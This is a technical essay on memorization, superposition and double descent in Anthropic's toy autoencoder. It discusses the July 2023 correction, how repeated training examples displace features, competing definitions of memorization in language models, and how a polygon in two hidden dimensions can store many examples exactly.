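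There was already a hint that the optimizer was involved. In the middle range, Jermyn saw some models briefly learn generalizing features and then lose them before the end of training. One of these models was trained on 10,000 examples, in which each feature appeared about ten times. If ten appearances were enough to make features the better solution, it would be odd for further training to remove them. It seems more likely that storing examples still gave a lower training loss at that dataset size, and that the optimizer was slowly moving towards that solution.

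### The July 2023 correction

The authors' general account is that neural networks represent things as directions in superposition. The middle regime worried them because its models did not fit a description in terms of either examples or features, and so might have been a counterexample. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that the original training procedure had often failed to find the best solution, and that the better solutions did consist of directions in superposition. The correction is only a few paragraphs long, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

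The three researchers trained models with various learning rates and looked for the lowest training loss at each training-set size. A memorizing solution had the lowest loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which the generalizing solution did. The original paper had placed this switch at around 5,000 examples.

They call the crossover a first-order phase transition, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as the melting of ice. Each solution has its own curve of training loss against T, and the two curves cross at about T = 500,000. The lowest achievable loss follows one curve up to the crossing and the other after it. At the crossing, the slope of the lowest loss and the best arrangement of the weights change abruptly, though the loss doesn't jump.

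The learning rate could matter so much because a nearly full network is hard to train. *Memory 1*, a blog post on how much linear layers can memorize, measures the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. Sharpness changes abruptly as the number of examples approaches the layer's capacity. The post conjectures that the examples begin to pull the weights in conflicting directions, leaving narrow valleys in the loss that only small steps can follow. Those layers differ from the toy autoencoder, but a polygon with a thousand corners in two dimensions seems at least as crowded as a layer near capacity.

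What the memorizing solution stores also changes with T. Up to about 1,000 examples, it stores each example separately. Between about 1,000 and 500,000, it gradually shifts to storing clusters of correlated examples, grouped by the features they share. Within these clusters, the examples form what the researchers call "triangles", which they don't explain.

The researchers attribute the change to the loss of orthogonality, and say that below about 1,000 examples the samples are mutually orthogonal with high probability. With the original paper's settings, any one pair is orthogonal with a probability of about 99%, but 1,000 examples make about 500,000 pairs, of which roughly 5,000 share a feature, so the whole set is not mutually orthogonal. The boundary at 1,000 is better understood as the point where small overlaps have become too numerous to ignore, which fits the researchers' description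 of a gradual change.

Shared features are a good basis for clusters because they reduce the error. Suppose k examples share one feature, and each has ten active features of equal strength. If the model gives all k the same hidden vector, its best output is their average, and the squared error per example is 0.9(1 − 1/k). For k examples with nothing in common, the error would be 1 − 1/k, so grouping by a shared feature reduces it by a tenth. This calculation ignores whether W, a linear map, can give all the examples in a cluster the same hidden vector, which must become very hard with many clusters.

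By the same calculation, the output becomes less specific as clusters grow. In a cluster of k examples, the shared feature contributes 0.1 to the reduction in error, whatever the value of k, and everything particular to the individual examples contributes 0.9/k. These contributions are about equal in a cluster of ten. In a cluster of a hundred, the shared feature accounts for over nine-tenths of the reduction, so the cluster is close to being a feature, although it is still a stored piece of the training set.

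That blurs the contrast between datapoint features and generalizing features. *Double Descent Demystified*, a blog post on linear regression, rejects the contrast outright. It compares datapoint features to the table of overlaps between training examples, and generalizing features to the table of how input features vary together. The two tables have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary along each independent direction, so they hold closely related information. An exact fit with few examples also uses only the overlaps between examples, and it can still predict well. In the earlier regression example, the fit to 50 examples was a sum of training inputs and still removed nearly half of the error.

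The objection is correct that storing examples doesn't by itself prevent a model from generalizing, but the contrast does hold in the toy model. The two solutions there are distinct arrangements of the weights whose training losses cross at a definite point, and the models that stored individual examples did no better on new data than a model that outputs zeros.

### Generalizing with a worse fit

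At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. The original models began storing features after about 5 appearances (5,000 examples), and those in Jermyn's replication after about 20 (20,000 examples). From those sizes up to 500,000 examples, models that stored features did so even though memorizing would have fitted their training data better.

The rule of ten appearances describes when this training procedure starts to find features. Features become the best way to fit the data only after about fifty times as many appearances. A more thorough optimizer would have memorized for longer, but this procedure missed the lowest training loss and so found the solution that works better on new examples.

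The two solutions probably fit almost equally well over much of this range. A model with five features in two dimensions can't get its loss much below 0.9988, and the two solutions tie at the crossover, so the memorizing solution must also have a training loss of about 0.999 at 500,000 examples. For some way below that size, the two losses can differ only by around a thousandth. With such a small difference, it is not surprising that 50,000 updates on a fixed schedule failed to find the better solution.

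Weight decay could be a second reason. The correction compares only training losses, but AdamW also shrinks the weights, and polygons with many corners need large weights. This could favour features even where they fit slightly worse. But Jermyn's test counts against this explanation, because the switch did not move when he changed the weight decay. The path the optimizer takes is therefore the more likely explanation, but nobody has described it in detail.

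### What remains of the double descent claim

The bump in the original curve for m = 2 lies in the same range of T as the failed runs, so it comes from models that had often not found the best solution. The curve accurately shows what one training recipe produces, but it is poor evidence of what happens to a model that fits its data as well as it can. Jermyn's loss of 5,000 shows how much the result can change even when the recipe is supposed to be the same.

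Better optimization can raise or lower a double descent peak, so it would not necessarily remove the bump. In *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Liu and Flanigan (2023) varied the initialization, normalization, batch size, learning rate and optimization algorithm. They found that double descent across model sizes appears if and only if the optimizer can reach a sufficiently low loss. Poor optimization flattens the peak because a model has to come close to fitting its training data before it can fit the accidental patterns in them. If the toy model behaves the same way, the original experiment understated the size of the bump.

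Incomplete training can also produce a peak where an exact fit would have none. When a linear relationship contains no noise and the model can express it fully, fitting it exactly at the interpolation threshold recovers the true weights. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) attributes double descent in noiseless regression entirely to optimization. Its bound on the error depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the input features' covariance, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary least. Gradient descent is slow along such directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred steps remove nearly all of the error along a direction with eigenvalue 1, but only about 1 percent along one with eigenvalue 0.001.

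With longer training, a bump left over from slow convergence should shrink, while one caused by fitting accidents should grow. In the m = 4 models of Henighan and colleagues, which seldom fail to train, the bump grew with more epochs. This growth and the bumps in their other models above m = 3 are the best evidence that the bump is more than an artifact. The July correction also offers indirect support, since the researchers attribute the training failures to the toy model's low hidden dimension and expect far fewer of them in realistic models.

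The runs at m = 4 agree with one another, but they could all have missed the same better solution. The longer runs also kept the same peak learning rate, whereas finding the memorizing solutions up to 500,000 examples required a search over learning rates. Anthropic does not give a crossover point for m = 4, so it is unclear how close those models came to their lowest training loss.

There are theoretical grounds for expecting a peak even with perfect optimization. *Double Descent Demystified* splits the error of a linear regression into parts, one of which becomes very large near the interpolation threshold:

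Σᵣ (1/σᵣ)(x · vᵣ)(uᵣ · E)

Each term corresponds to one independent direction of variation in the training inputs. The singular value σᵣ measures how much the inputs vary along the direction vᵣ, and x · vᵣ is how far the new input x extends along it. E lists the errors that even the best possible model of this type would make on the training examples, and uᵣ picks out the pattern of those errors attributed to direction r. The sum becomes large only when some σᵣ is small, new inputs extend along that direction, and E is not zero. In experiments on three real data sets and one artificial one, removing any one of these three conditions made the spike shrink or vanish.

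E can consist entirely of what the model cannot express, as in the earlier regression with missing inputs, so the toy model should have a large E however well it trains. The formula covers only linear regression, and the post extends it to Henighan and colleagues' autoencoders as an intuition, without a derivation.

Even if the bump is real, the original account of it needs revising. Henighan and colleagues describe double descent as occurring while models move from storing examples to storing features. In their experiment, exact memorization broke down at around 1,000 examples and features appeared soon after, at around 5,000. With better optimization, exact memorization still ends at about 1,000 examples, but the switch to features doesn't happen until about 500,000. Nakkiran and colleagues' reasoning implies that test loss should peak near the largest training set the model can fit almost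 exactly, which is about 1,000 examples. A peak there would mark the end of exact memorization, at a training set size far smaller than the one at which the model starts storing features.

The effects of weight decay also suggest that the height of the bump and the location of the switch to features have different causes. Raising weight decay to 1.0 removed the bump at m = 4, while the amounts Jermyn tried had no visible effect on where the switch happened. However, these were different experiments, and his settings may not have gone as high.

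The test loss of well-optimized models might stay above 1 throughout the range from 1,000 to 500,000 examples, then drop when the solution changes. Or it might fall gradually as clusters grow and shared features make up more of their outputs, so that it has little further to fall when the solution changes. Either would count as double descent if the loss first rises above its starting level, but only the first would tie the second descent to the arrival of generalizing features.

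Nobody appears to have published the curve that would decide between them. The July correction discusses only training loss. Evidence from related models is also mixed and offers little guidance. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes conflicting results for diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from their inputs. One earlier study found a peak in a simplified model, but the peak vanished in a limiting case. Another found double descent over training time in measures of image quality but not in test loss. The missing experiment on the toy autoencoder is fairly small. It would repeat the learning-rate search at each training-set size, keep the model with the lowest training loss, and measure its error on new examples.

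## Repeated examples and what counts as memorization

In all the experiments so far, each training example appeared once. Real training data contain many repeats, especially in text from the web. Henighan and colleagues suggested that Jermyn try repeating examples in the toy model, and he found that one network can store both features and individual examples. Repeats also make memorization harder to define, because a language model ought to learn a text that recurs often enough.

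### Examples that displace features

Jermyn used models with two hidden dimensions and training sets large enough for the models to store features. Two or three copies of an example made no visible difference, but with more copies the models stored a mixture of features and the repeated example. One model trained on 30,000 examples, with one example appearing five times. It still stored five directions, but one belonged to the repeated example instead of a feature.

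When several examples were repeated, each one displaced a feature. When more than five were repeated, the model stored five of them and no features. Such a model has learned nothing that helps on new data, apart from what its biases capture.

### How many copies it takes

Jermyn explains the displacement by comparing how much each option reduces the loss. Suppose active features have a typical strength A. A feature appears T(1−S) times in the training set, so learning it perfectly gains about A·T(1−S). An example has n(1−S) active features, so storing an example that appears R times gains about R·n·A(1−S). Storing the example pays when

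R·n·A(1−S) > A·T(1−S), or R > T/n

The strength and the sparsity cancel. Jermyn dropped constant factors along the way, so the real threshold could be some multiple of T/n.

The squared error gives the same threshold. Each example has length 1, so perfectly storing an example that appears R times removes R from the total squared error. The total over all T examples is T, and the n features contribute equally to it, so learning one feature perfectly removes T/n. At T = 30,000 and n = 10,000, that is 3. Storing an example therefore reduces the error less than learning a feature if the example appears twice, equally if it appears three times, and more if it appears five times, which matches what Jermyn saw.

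To test the rule, he trained models with a single repeated example in two setups, one with 10,000 features at sparsity 0.999 and one with 1,000 features at sparsity 0.99. He counted the example as memorized if its data dimensionality was in the top 0.1 percent of the training set. At larger values of T/n, the boundary between memorized and unmemorized examples followed the line R = 0.4 T/n. With 100,000 examples and 10,000 features, that puts the boundary at about four copies.

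The rule fails when T/n is low, because models then needed more than T/n copies. At T = 30,000 the line gives 1.2 copies, but two or three copies had no visible effect. The data were also noisy, which Jermyn thinks may be partly because models with two hidden dimensions are difficult to train.

The constant of 0.4 is hard to explain by the loss alone. At T = 100,000, a feature is worth 10 and four copies of an example are worth only 4, so replacing the feature with the example would raise the training loss. Perhaps an example can reach the top 0.1 percent, a criterion Jermyn calls a rough proxy, without fully displacing a feature. The models may also have missed the best solution, since according to the July 2023 correction, memorizing fits better than storing features up to about 500,000 examples.

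The experiment also can't confirm that sparsity cancels. Both setups have ten active features per example, so T/n is always a tenth of the number of times a feature appears. The line R = 0.4 T/n could equally mean one copy for every 25 appearances of a feature. Distinguishing these two interpretations would require a setup with more or fewer active features per example.

Near the boundary, Jermyn saw some models give the repeated example its own direction and then lose it later in training.

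### Fewer features than the true process

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter questioned whether even the original polygons count as memorization. Henighan and colleagues had summarized their result by saying that overfitting corresponds to storing data points instead of features. The commenter pointed out that the training data could come either from n features that switch on independently or from T features that each produce exactly one training example. The experimenters know that the n-feature process is the real one, but the network is trained only on the examples. If T is below n, the T-feature account explains those examples just as well with fewer features. On this view, calling the polygon a failure to generalize assumes that the n-feature process is the true one.

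The commenter admitted that the T-feature account seems suspicious, because nothing learned from one example helps with any other. But when the examples are few and nearly orthogonal, the n-feature account has the same problem, because hardly any feature occurs twice.

Counting features makes the T-feature account look simpler than it is. Each feature is a particular combination of about ten of the 10,000 inputs, at particular strengths, so describing it takes as much information as describing the example itself.

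Taken literally, the account also fits the training set badly. If the data came from a pool of 30 equally likely examples, the chance of drawing 30 different ones in a row would be about one in a trillion. A larger pool makes repeats rarer but requires more features. Even a pool of 10,000, which would need as many features as the true process, would probably produce a repeat within about 120 draws. In the original experiment, the models still stored examples one by one at around T = 700. At that size, a typical example shares a feature with about seven others, and under the T-feature account, every such overlap must be a coincidence.

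So the condition T < n is too loose. The objection is convincing for a few dozen examples but weak for several hundred. Still, it identifies a real limit of the training procedure, because explaining why examples overlap or why none of them repeat does not lower the training loss.

Olah replied that only the n-feature solution does better than random on new data, but he thought the objection had some merit. Other processes could produce similar small data sets and generalize differently, so the choice depends on what one thinks natural data are like. His intuition was that language has an enormous number of features, many of them extremely rare, such as those for particular people, restaurants or street intersections. Language data sets are large, but he expected repeated examples to make parts of them behave like small ones.

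The test loss can't settle the dispute, because it is measured on examples from the n-feature process, and the commenter had not denied that features work better on such examples. The advantage is also small enough that a few repeated examples in the test set would reverse it. A model with five features has a test loss of about 0.9988 at best. A model that reproduced its stored examples perfectly and had a loss of 1 on everything else would do better overall if more than about one test example in 800 were a copy of a stored one.

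Natural text easily exceeds that rate. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that about 38,000 of 2 million news articles (about one in 53) had a near-duplicate in the same collection. Olah's intuition about repeats is therefore plausible, but it also supports the commenter's argument, because storing examples that recur can be the better way to predict new data.

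### A verse that many documents quote

Olah had said in the same discussion that language models should memorize some texts, including the Bible and the US Constitution. Another participant thought that a Bible verse was better described as a feature, because many documents quote it and any new document has a real chance of containing it. On this view, learning the verse is much like learning a common phrase of two or three words. The participant wanted to reserve "memorization" for learning ways in which the training data differ from the distribution they came from, such as a string that appears in one training example and has almost no chance of appearing again. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction in terms of information.

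Olah answered that he used "memorization" neutrally, to describe a model that produces long quotations verbatim when given the beginning. The simplest mechanism he could imagine was a text detector like those in the lookup table. Unlike a normal feature, such a detector matches one exact sequence of tokens (words or parts of words).

The participant defines memorization by where a text occurs, and Olah defines it by how the network produces the text. Jermyn's example with five copies shows that the two definitions can give different answers. If he inserted the copies by hand, the stored direction is useless on new data. But if the source really produces that example once in 6,000 draws, the direction is more useful on new data than the feature it displaced. The weights are the same in both cases, so inspecting them can show that a model has stored an example but not whether storing it was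 a mistake.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, avoid the dispute by calling all verbatim reproduction memorization and sorting it by likely cause. They use "recitation" for text with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as much-quoted Bible verses and software licences. "Reconstruction" is the continuation of a predictable pattern, such as a counting sequence, and "recollection" is everything else. Scripture falls into more than one category, since recollected text also includes a good deal of liturgy. They conjecture that models learn the slight differences between translations.

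### Leaving a text out of training

Verbatim output is weak evidence of memorization unless one knows what the model would have done without training on the text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a language model instructed to repeat passages word for word did so equally well for Wikipedia passages from its training data and for passages from entries that appeared later.

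Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual memorization makes the missing comparison. It measures how much worse models do on a text when it is absent from their training data:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's performance on text x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. In the toy model, with M as the reduction in squared error, an example in a clean polygon scores about 1 because models that trained on it reproduce it, and models that didn't do no better on it than a model that outputs zeros.

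Retraining once for every document would take a great deal of compute, and random variation between training runs would hide the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could score every document using the same 400 models. They measured performance as the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

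An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it were 65 percentage points more accurate on it than models that were not. A stock-options article that follows a template scored about 0.04. Texts of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores, because models predicted the easiest texts well without training on them and the hardest badly even after training.

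By this measure, a model barely memorizes a widely quoted verse. Suppose 20 documents quote it and the model trains on a random quarter of the collection. If that quarter leaves out one of these documents, it still has a 99.6 percent chance of including at least one of the others. Zhang and colleagues intended this result because they wanted to separate rare information from common phrases and public knowledge. Their definition therefore supports the participant who called the verse a feature.

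The method takes too much compute for large models, and substitutes that need less can produce different results. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use a stricter measure, counting a string as memorized only when the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without the string ever reaches. Since they couldn't retrain a large model for every string, they used a second model with a different training corpus as a stand-in. Both models reproduced a passage from the Book of Acts perfectly, so Ghosh and colleagues treat the passage as predictable from context and probably not memorized.

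That inference is weak, because both corpora very likely contain the Bible. The problem is clearer in another of their examples, a piece of web code containing a cryptographic hash, which is a long string of characters that can't be predicted from the surrounding text. Both models complete it perfectly, so both must have learned it from their training data. The second model's success shows that the string is common, not that a model could work it out.

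*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) presents a measure that needs only one model. It compares the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after random openings from the training data. Between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorized had continuations that were likely after many openings. A verse should still count as memorized under this test, because its second half is likely only after its first half. A long counting sequence should too, although continuing it requires no memorization. In an experiment on real text, the measure correlated fairly well with counterfactual memorization (0.71), but the experiment used only 50 sequences, all ending in names such as "United States of America".

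### Near-duplicates

Counterfactual memorization can miss what a model has memorized when a text has many near-copies. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a training set with many versions of one document, each with a random change to a single token. Removing any one version would make almost no difference, so each would score close to zero, although the model would clearly have memorized something. Likewise, if an example appears 50 times in the toy model's training set and has its own direction, removing one copy changes almost nothing.

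Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 records that each came in five versions, the original and four copies with one token of the answer changed. They trained 1,000 models, and each version had a one-half chance of being in a given model's training data. Among the models trained without a given version, only one in 16 would also lack the other four.

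| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss when the record is left out | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (BLEU score) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The records with near-copies scored about a third as high on counterfactual memorization as unique records, yet the models reproduced their answers far more closely. This matters for privacy because a low score could make a record seem safe when a model can reproduce it almost word for word. Meeus and colleagues recommend measuring the influence of every training record on the text. The largest influence was about nine times the second largest for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for a record with near-copies.

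Another solution is to remove more than one document at a time, for instance every document that quotes the verse. The LessWrong participant pointed out that as the definition of a near-duplicate loosens, one ends up removing every document about frogs, and the test then measures generalization. The participant proposed using the complexity of the removal rule as the measure. Under this proposal, a model has memorized a text if a very simple rule picks out a limited number of documents whose removal destroys the model's performance on that text. The number must be limited because a rule such as "remove all but the first document" is also simple, and it would destroy performance on every text.

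Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this proposal in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected sequences of 50 tokens that a language model could complete verbatim, about 150,000 for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They then trained new models from scratch without those sequences. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them when they had deleted only exact copies from the training data, and about 1 percent when they had deleted every passage that shared a run of five tokens with one of the sequences.

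Most of the completions that survived the narrow rule therefore depended on passages that overlapped with the deleted text. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. The surviving text included famous quotations under the narrow rule, but was mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals under the strict rule.

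## How two dimensions can hold many training examples

The toy model can store dozens of training examples separately in two hidden numbers. Henighan and colleagues state that, with infinite floating-point precision, two dimensions are enough for any number of orthonormal examples (examples of length 1 at right angles to one another). Their demonstration is in a notebook linked from the paper. The proof below is an independent reconstruction, and the figures based on it are calculations, not measurements on trained models.

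### A polygon that reproduces its examples exactly

The inputs have no negative entries, so two examples can be orthogonal only if no feature is active in both. Each active feature therefore belongs to exactly one example. Let X be the grid whose T columns are the training examples, with T at least 3, and let A be a grid with two rows whose columns a₁ to a_T are evenly spaced on a circle of radius r. Now choose the weights and biases as follows:

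W = AXᵀ

bₖ = −(r² − 1)Xᵢₖ for each feature k of example i

Xᵢₖ is the strength of feature k in example i. Features that appear in no example get a weight and bias of zero.

Suppose the input is example i. Multiplying it by Xᵀ gives its overlap with every stored example, which is 1 for itself and 0 for the rest, so the hidden vector is aᵢ, the example's own corner. On the way out, feature k of example j receives Xⱼₖ(aⱼ · aᵢ), which equals Xⱼₖr² cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two corners. Adding the bias gives

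Xⱼₖ[1 − r²(1 − cos θ)]

For example i itself, θ is 0 and the bracket is 1, so the output is exactly right. For every other example the output should be zero, and the ReLU makes it zero as long as the bracket is not positive. The nearest corners, 2π/T radians away, set the strictest condition:

r² ≥ 1/(1 − cos(2π/T))

Some r satisfies this for every T, which proves the claim.

Each output is positive on one side of a straight line in the plane, and the line for training example i cuts corner i off from the others. Such lines exist for any regular polygon, but the piece cut off gets thinner as the number of corners grows.

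No other choice of weights allows a smaller polygon. Let w be the output weights of feature k in example i. The output must be Xᵢₖ at corner i and at most zero at both neighbouring corners. The average of those two neighbours is aᵢ cos(2π/T), so w · aᵢ must be at least Xᵢₖ/(1 − cos(2π/T)). The bias must then be at least as negative as in the construction at its smallest r. Since the model uses the same weights for compression, multiplying the inequality for w · aᵢ by Xᵢₖ and summing over the example's features gives the same condition on r² as before.

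### What the ReLU and the fixed strengths contribute

The construction depends on the ReLU at the output. Without it, the outputs for all T examples would lie in a single plane, and the training loss could not fall below (T − 3)/T, which is 0.9 for 30 examples.

This may explain a result in *More findings on memorization and double descent*. Hobbhahn trained networks on inputs with a single active feature, the simplest orthonormal set. The ReLU output model could store a practically unbounded number of them, and he attributed its remaining errors to weight decay and other training settings. A network with a ReLU in the middle did poorly when it had far fewer hidden units than examples, and he suggested that the middle ReLU makes superposition harder. But that network also had no ReLU at the output, which alone rules out exact storage.

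Identifying an example is much easier than reproducing it. Corner i has a higher reading along its own direction than any other corner does, so the largest reading identifies the example even without a ReLU. Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative models of superposition*, trained a two-dimensional model with no ReLU on 100 features, with a loss that counted only the error on one target feature. The model's largest output was correct for 31 of the features when other, weaker features were usually active during training, and for more than 50 when none were. They expect no fixed limit in the second case. Such a model would do badly on the ordinary reconstruction loss, because the outputs for neighbouring features would also be high. The toy autoencoder needs its large weights and biases to make all the wrong outputs zero.

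The construction also relies on each example always having the same strength. If the input is example i scaled down to strength u, the output is zero unless u exceeds cos(2π/T). This cutoff is 0.31 for T = 5, 0.81 for T = 10 and 0.98 for T = 30. It does not affect training examples, because they repeat exactly, but a feature can have any strength between 0 and 1. With ten features arranged this way, the output would be zero for most of their appearances.

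*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) describes the same kind of distortion in larger models with separate weights for compression and decompression. One of its trained models, with 512 features, multiplies each feature by about 1.29 and subtracts about 0.18. Without interference, a feature of strength 1 would come out at 1.11, one of strength 0.5 at 0.47 and one of strength 0.1 at zero.

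This helps explain why feature polygons have few corners while polygons of examples can have many. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyses feature polygons with five to eight corners, where the slope of the loss is zero. Features can still vary in strength in polygons of that size.

### How fast the weights and biases grow

Because the columns of X are orthonormal, W has the same squared norm as A, which is Tr². For large T, 1 − cos(2π/T) is close to 2π²/T², so the smallest possible r² is about T²/(2π²). The squared norm of W then grows as T³/(2π²). The squared norm of the bias is T(r² − 1)², which grows as T⁵.

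| Examples T | Smallest r² | Weight norm | Bias norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 13 |
| 30 | 46 | 37 | 245 |
| 100 | 507 | 225 | 5,058 |
| 1,000 | 50,661 | 7,118 | 1.6 million |

The bias norm exceeds the weight norm when r² − 1 is greater than r, that is, when r² is above about 2.62. A hexagon has r² = 2 and a heptagon 2.66, so the bias norm first exceeds the weight norm at seven examples. Jermyn's measured norms cross in the same order.

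The measured lengths follow the construction until they peak around T = 30, then fall rapidly, while r keeps growing almost in proportion to T. This fall is compatible with the plateau Jermyn saw in the paper's overall weight norm. When the examples are nearly orthogonal, the weight norm is about r√T, so if it stays the same while T grows tenfold, each hidden vector must become about three times shorter.

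### Precision, step size and weight decay

With an exact polygon, each output is the small difference between two large numbers. At T = 100, the reading at the correct corner is 507 times the feature's strength, and the bias subtracts 506 times that strength. A rounding error in either number appears in full in the difference. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where the relative rounding error is up to about 6 parts in 100 million, this error would be as large as the output at about 18,000 examples. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large networks, this would happen at about 70 examples.

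Numerical precision is therefore unlikely to explain a peak at 30, unless the researchers trained in a 16-bit format. The same cancellation makes the polygon hard to train. If a hidden vector at T = 100 is 1 percent too long, the model reproduces the example at six times its proper strength. Gradient descent has to keep the weights within a very narrow range while changing the biases by a large amount.

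The training schedule also limits how far the biases can move from zero. An AdamW update typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, and the learning rates add up to 25 over the 50,000 updates of the original schedule. If the weight decay of 0.01 applies to biases as well as weights, it lowers the limit from about 25 to about 22.

An example's strongest feature has a typical strength of 0.5, so it needs a bias of about −0.5(r² − 1), which is −22 at T = 30 and −253 at T = 100. By this estimate, training on the original schedule could produce an exact polygon for up to about 30 examples, which is also where the measured lengths peak. The agreement is suggestive, but the limit on each step is approximate and nobody has tested the explanation. If it is right, longer training should move the peak to larger training sets.

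The explanation might also be incomplete, since a weight norm that rises and then falls isn't specific to polygons. The blog post *How does memorization affect l2?* reports the same pattern in a network that memorizes random inputs with random labels. A limit on the biases explains why the vectors stop getting longer, but it doesn't by itself explain why they become so much shorter.

Weight decay limits how large parameters can grow, however long training lasts. It pulls harder on larger parameters, and it balances the largest steady push from the data when a parameter reaches about 1 divided by the weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.01, no bias can stay much beyond 100, which allows an exact polygon of about 63 examples; at 1.0 the limit is 1, which allows seven. Jermyn found that weight decay did not affect the dataset size at which models began to store features. This is consistent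 with these limits because that switch happens at thousands of examples, far more than the number at which exact polygons become impossible at his default settings.

A model can keep the polygon after it can no longer reproduce each example exactly. Suppose r² stays at 46, the value for 30 examples, while the training set grows to 100. If the model keeps the corners evenly spaced and adjusts the bias to minimize the loss, it outputs each example at 38 percent strength, plus 29 percent of each neighbour and a trace of the next two. The squared error is 0.55, so the model still stores a good deal about its examples. Because the polygon is still regular, every example has a data dimensionality of exactly 2/T. This could be why the original models stayed on the m/T line until about 700 examples, although their vectors had begun to shorten at 30.

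In the failed runs that left the points on two circles, Henighan and colleagues noticed that the model needs a large angular gap between neighbouring points on different circles. The construction gives the size of this gap. When 30 examples form a regular polygon, their hidden vectors have length 6.8 and are 12 degrees apart. If one vector has length 6 instead, it must be about 30 degrees from a full-length neighbour, because otherwise no suitable line can separate it from the others.

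### When examples share features

The explanation so far assumes that the examples are orthogonal. But in the experiment, about 1 percent of pairs of examples share a feature, so each example overlaps with about one other at T = 100 and about ten at T = 1,000.

The plain construction can fail if just two training examples overlap. Two examples that share one feature typically have an overlap of about 0.1. When one of them is the input, the hidden vector is its own corner plus a tenth of the other's. Since r² is 507 at T = 100, the added tenth changes the readings by up to 50, while the correct remainder is 1.

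A trained model can do better by adjusting W so that each example still lands on its own corner. But shared features also restrict which corners can be next to each other. If exactly two examples contain a feature, the output for that feature must be positive for both and zero for all the others, so one straight line has to cut off both corners and no others. When every example also has at least one feature of its own, all the hidden vectors are corners of a convex shape, and a line can cut off just two corners only if they are neighbours. This holds whether or not the model uses the same weights in both directions.

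Each corner has only two neighbours, so an example that shares a different feature with each of three others can't be stored exactly alongside them. At T = 30, only about one training set in ten contains an example with three or more such partners. At T = 100, about 8 percent of examples have that many, and at T = 1,000 nearly all do.

The damage is gradual, because one shared feature accounts for only about a tenth of an example's squared length. At T = 100, about 10 percent of an example's active features also appear in another example. This rises to half at T = 700 and 63 percent at T = 1,000. The calculation doesn't predict a sharp onset of disorder, which fits the wide gap between Jermyn's estimate of 100 examples and the original 700. But it shows why storing examples separately would stop working at around 1,000, when most of an example's active features are shared and, as Anthropic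 reported, the best solutions begin to form clusters.

The same geometry suggests why clusters would form. A line can cut off a run of neighbouring corners as easily as a single one, so a model can represent a shared feature by placing the examples that contain it side by side. But each example has about ten active features and can't be next to all the examples it shares one with. The arrangement would therefore reflect only some of the shared features, and the model would make errors on the others.

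### What the model returns for an unseen input

For a new input, the construction computes the input's overlap with every stored example and adds up the corresponding corners, each weighted by its overlap. This sum is the hidden vector, and the output depends only on it. If the new input shares no features with the training set, the hidden vector is zero. When T is at least 4, the biases then keep every value at or below zero before the ReLU, so the model outputs all zeros.

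On small training sets, the network outputs zero for most new inputs, which gives a squared error of exactly 1. At T = 30, about three-quarters of new inputs share no feature with any stored example. The rest usually have one overlap of about 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.98, so their output is also zero.

A closer match can retrieve a stored example. In a pentagon, a new input that overlaps one example by 0.7 and the others by zero retrieves that example at 57 percent of its strength. With 30 examples, the same overlap retrieves nothing. As the number of examples grows, an input must match a single example more closely to retrieve it, until only a nearly identical input works.

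When an input overlaps with several stored examples, the overlaps can add up or cancel. For example, suppose the input is an equal mixture of two stored examples, rescaled to length 1. If the two examples sit at opposite corners, they cancel and the model returns nothing. If they sit at neighbouring corners and T = 100, the hidden vector is 1.4 times as long as a stored one. The model then returns both examples at about 210 times their proper strength, along with more than 20 others from the same side of the circle. In every case, the output omits any parts of a new input that the training set lacked, because the weights for those features are zero.

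A hidden vector only 10 percent longer than a stored one produces a squared error of about 20,000 at T = 100. So a small share of the test inputs could produce an average test loss in the thousands, like Jermyn's, while the others have a loss near 1. Nobody appears to have published how the loss varied between test inputs in his models.

### More dimensions, unequal lengths and separate weights

Adding hidden dimensions sharply reduces the required weights and biases. The condition on r² is the same, but with the smallest angle between any two hidden vectors in place of 2π/T, and that angle can be larger on a sphere than on a circle. For 100 examples, the required r² falls from 507 in two dimensions to about 15 in three. In m dimensions, it grows roughly as T to the power 2/(m − 1). Up to 2m examples need no bias, because their hidden vectors can point in opposite directions along m perpendicular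 axes.

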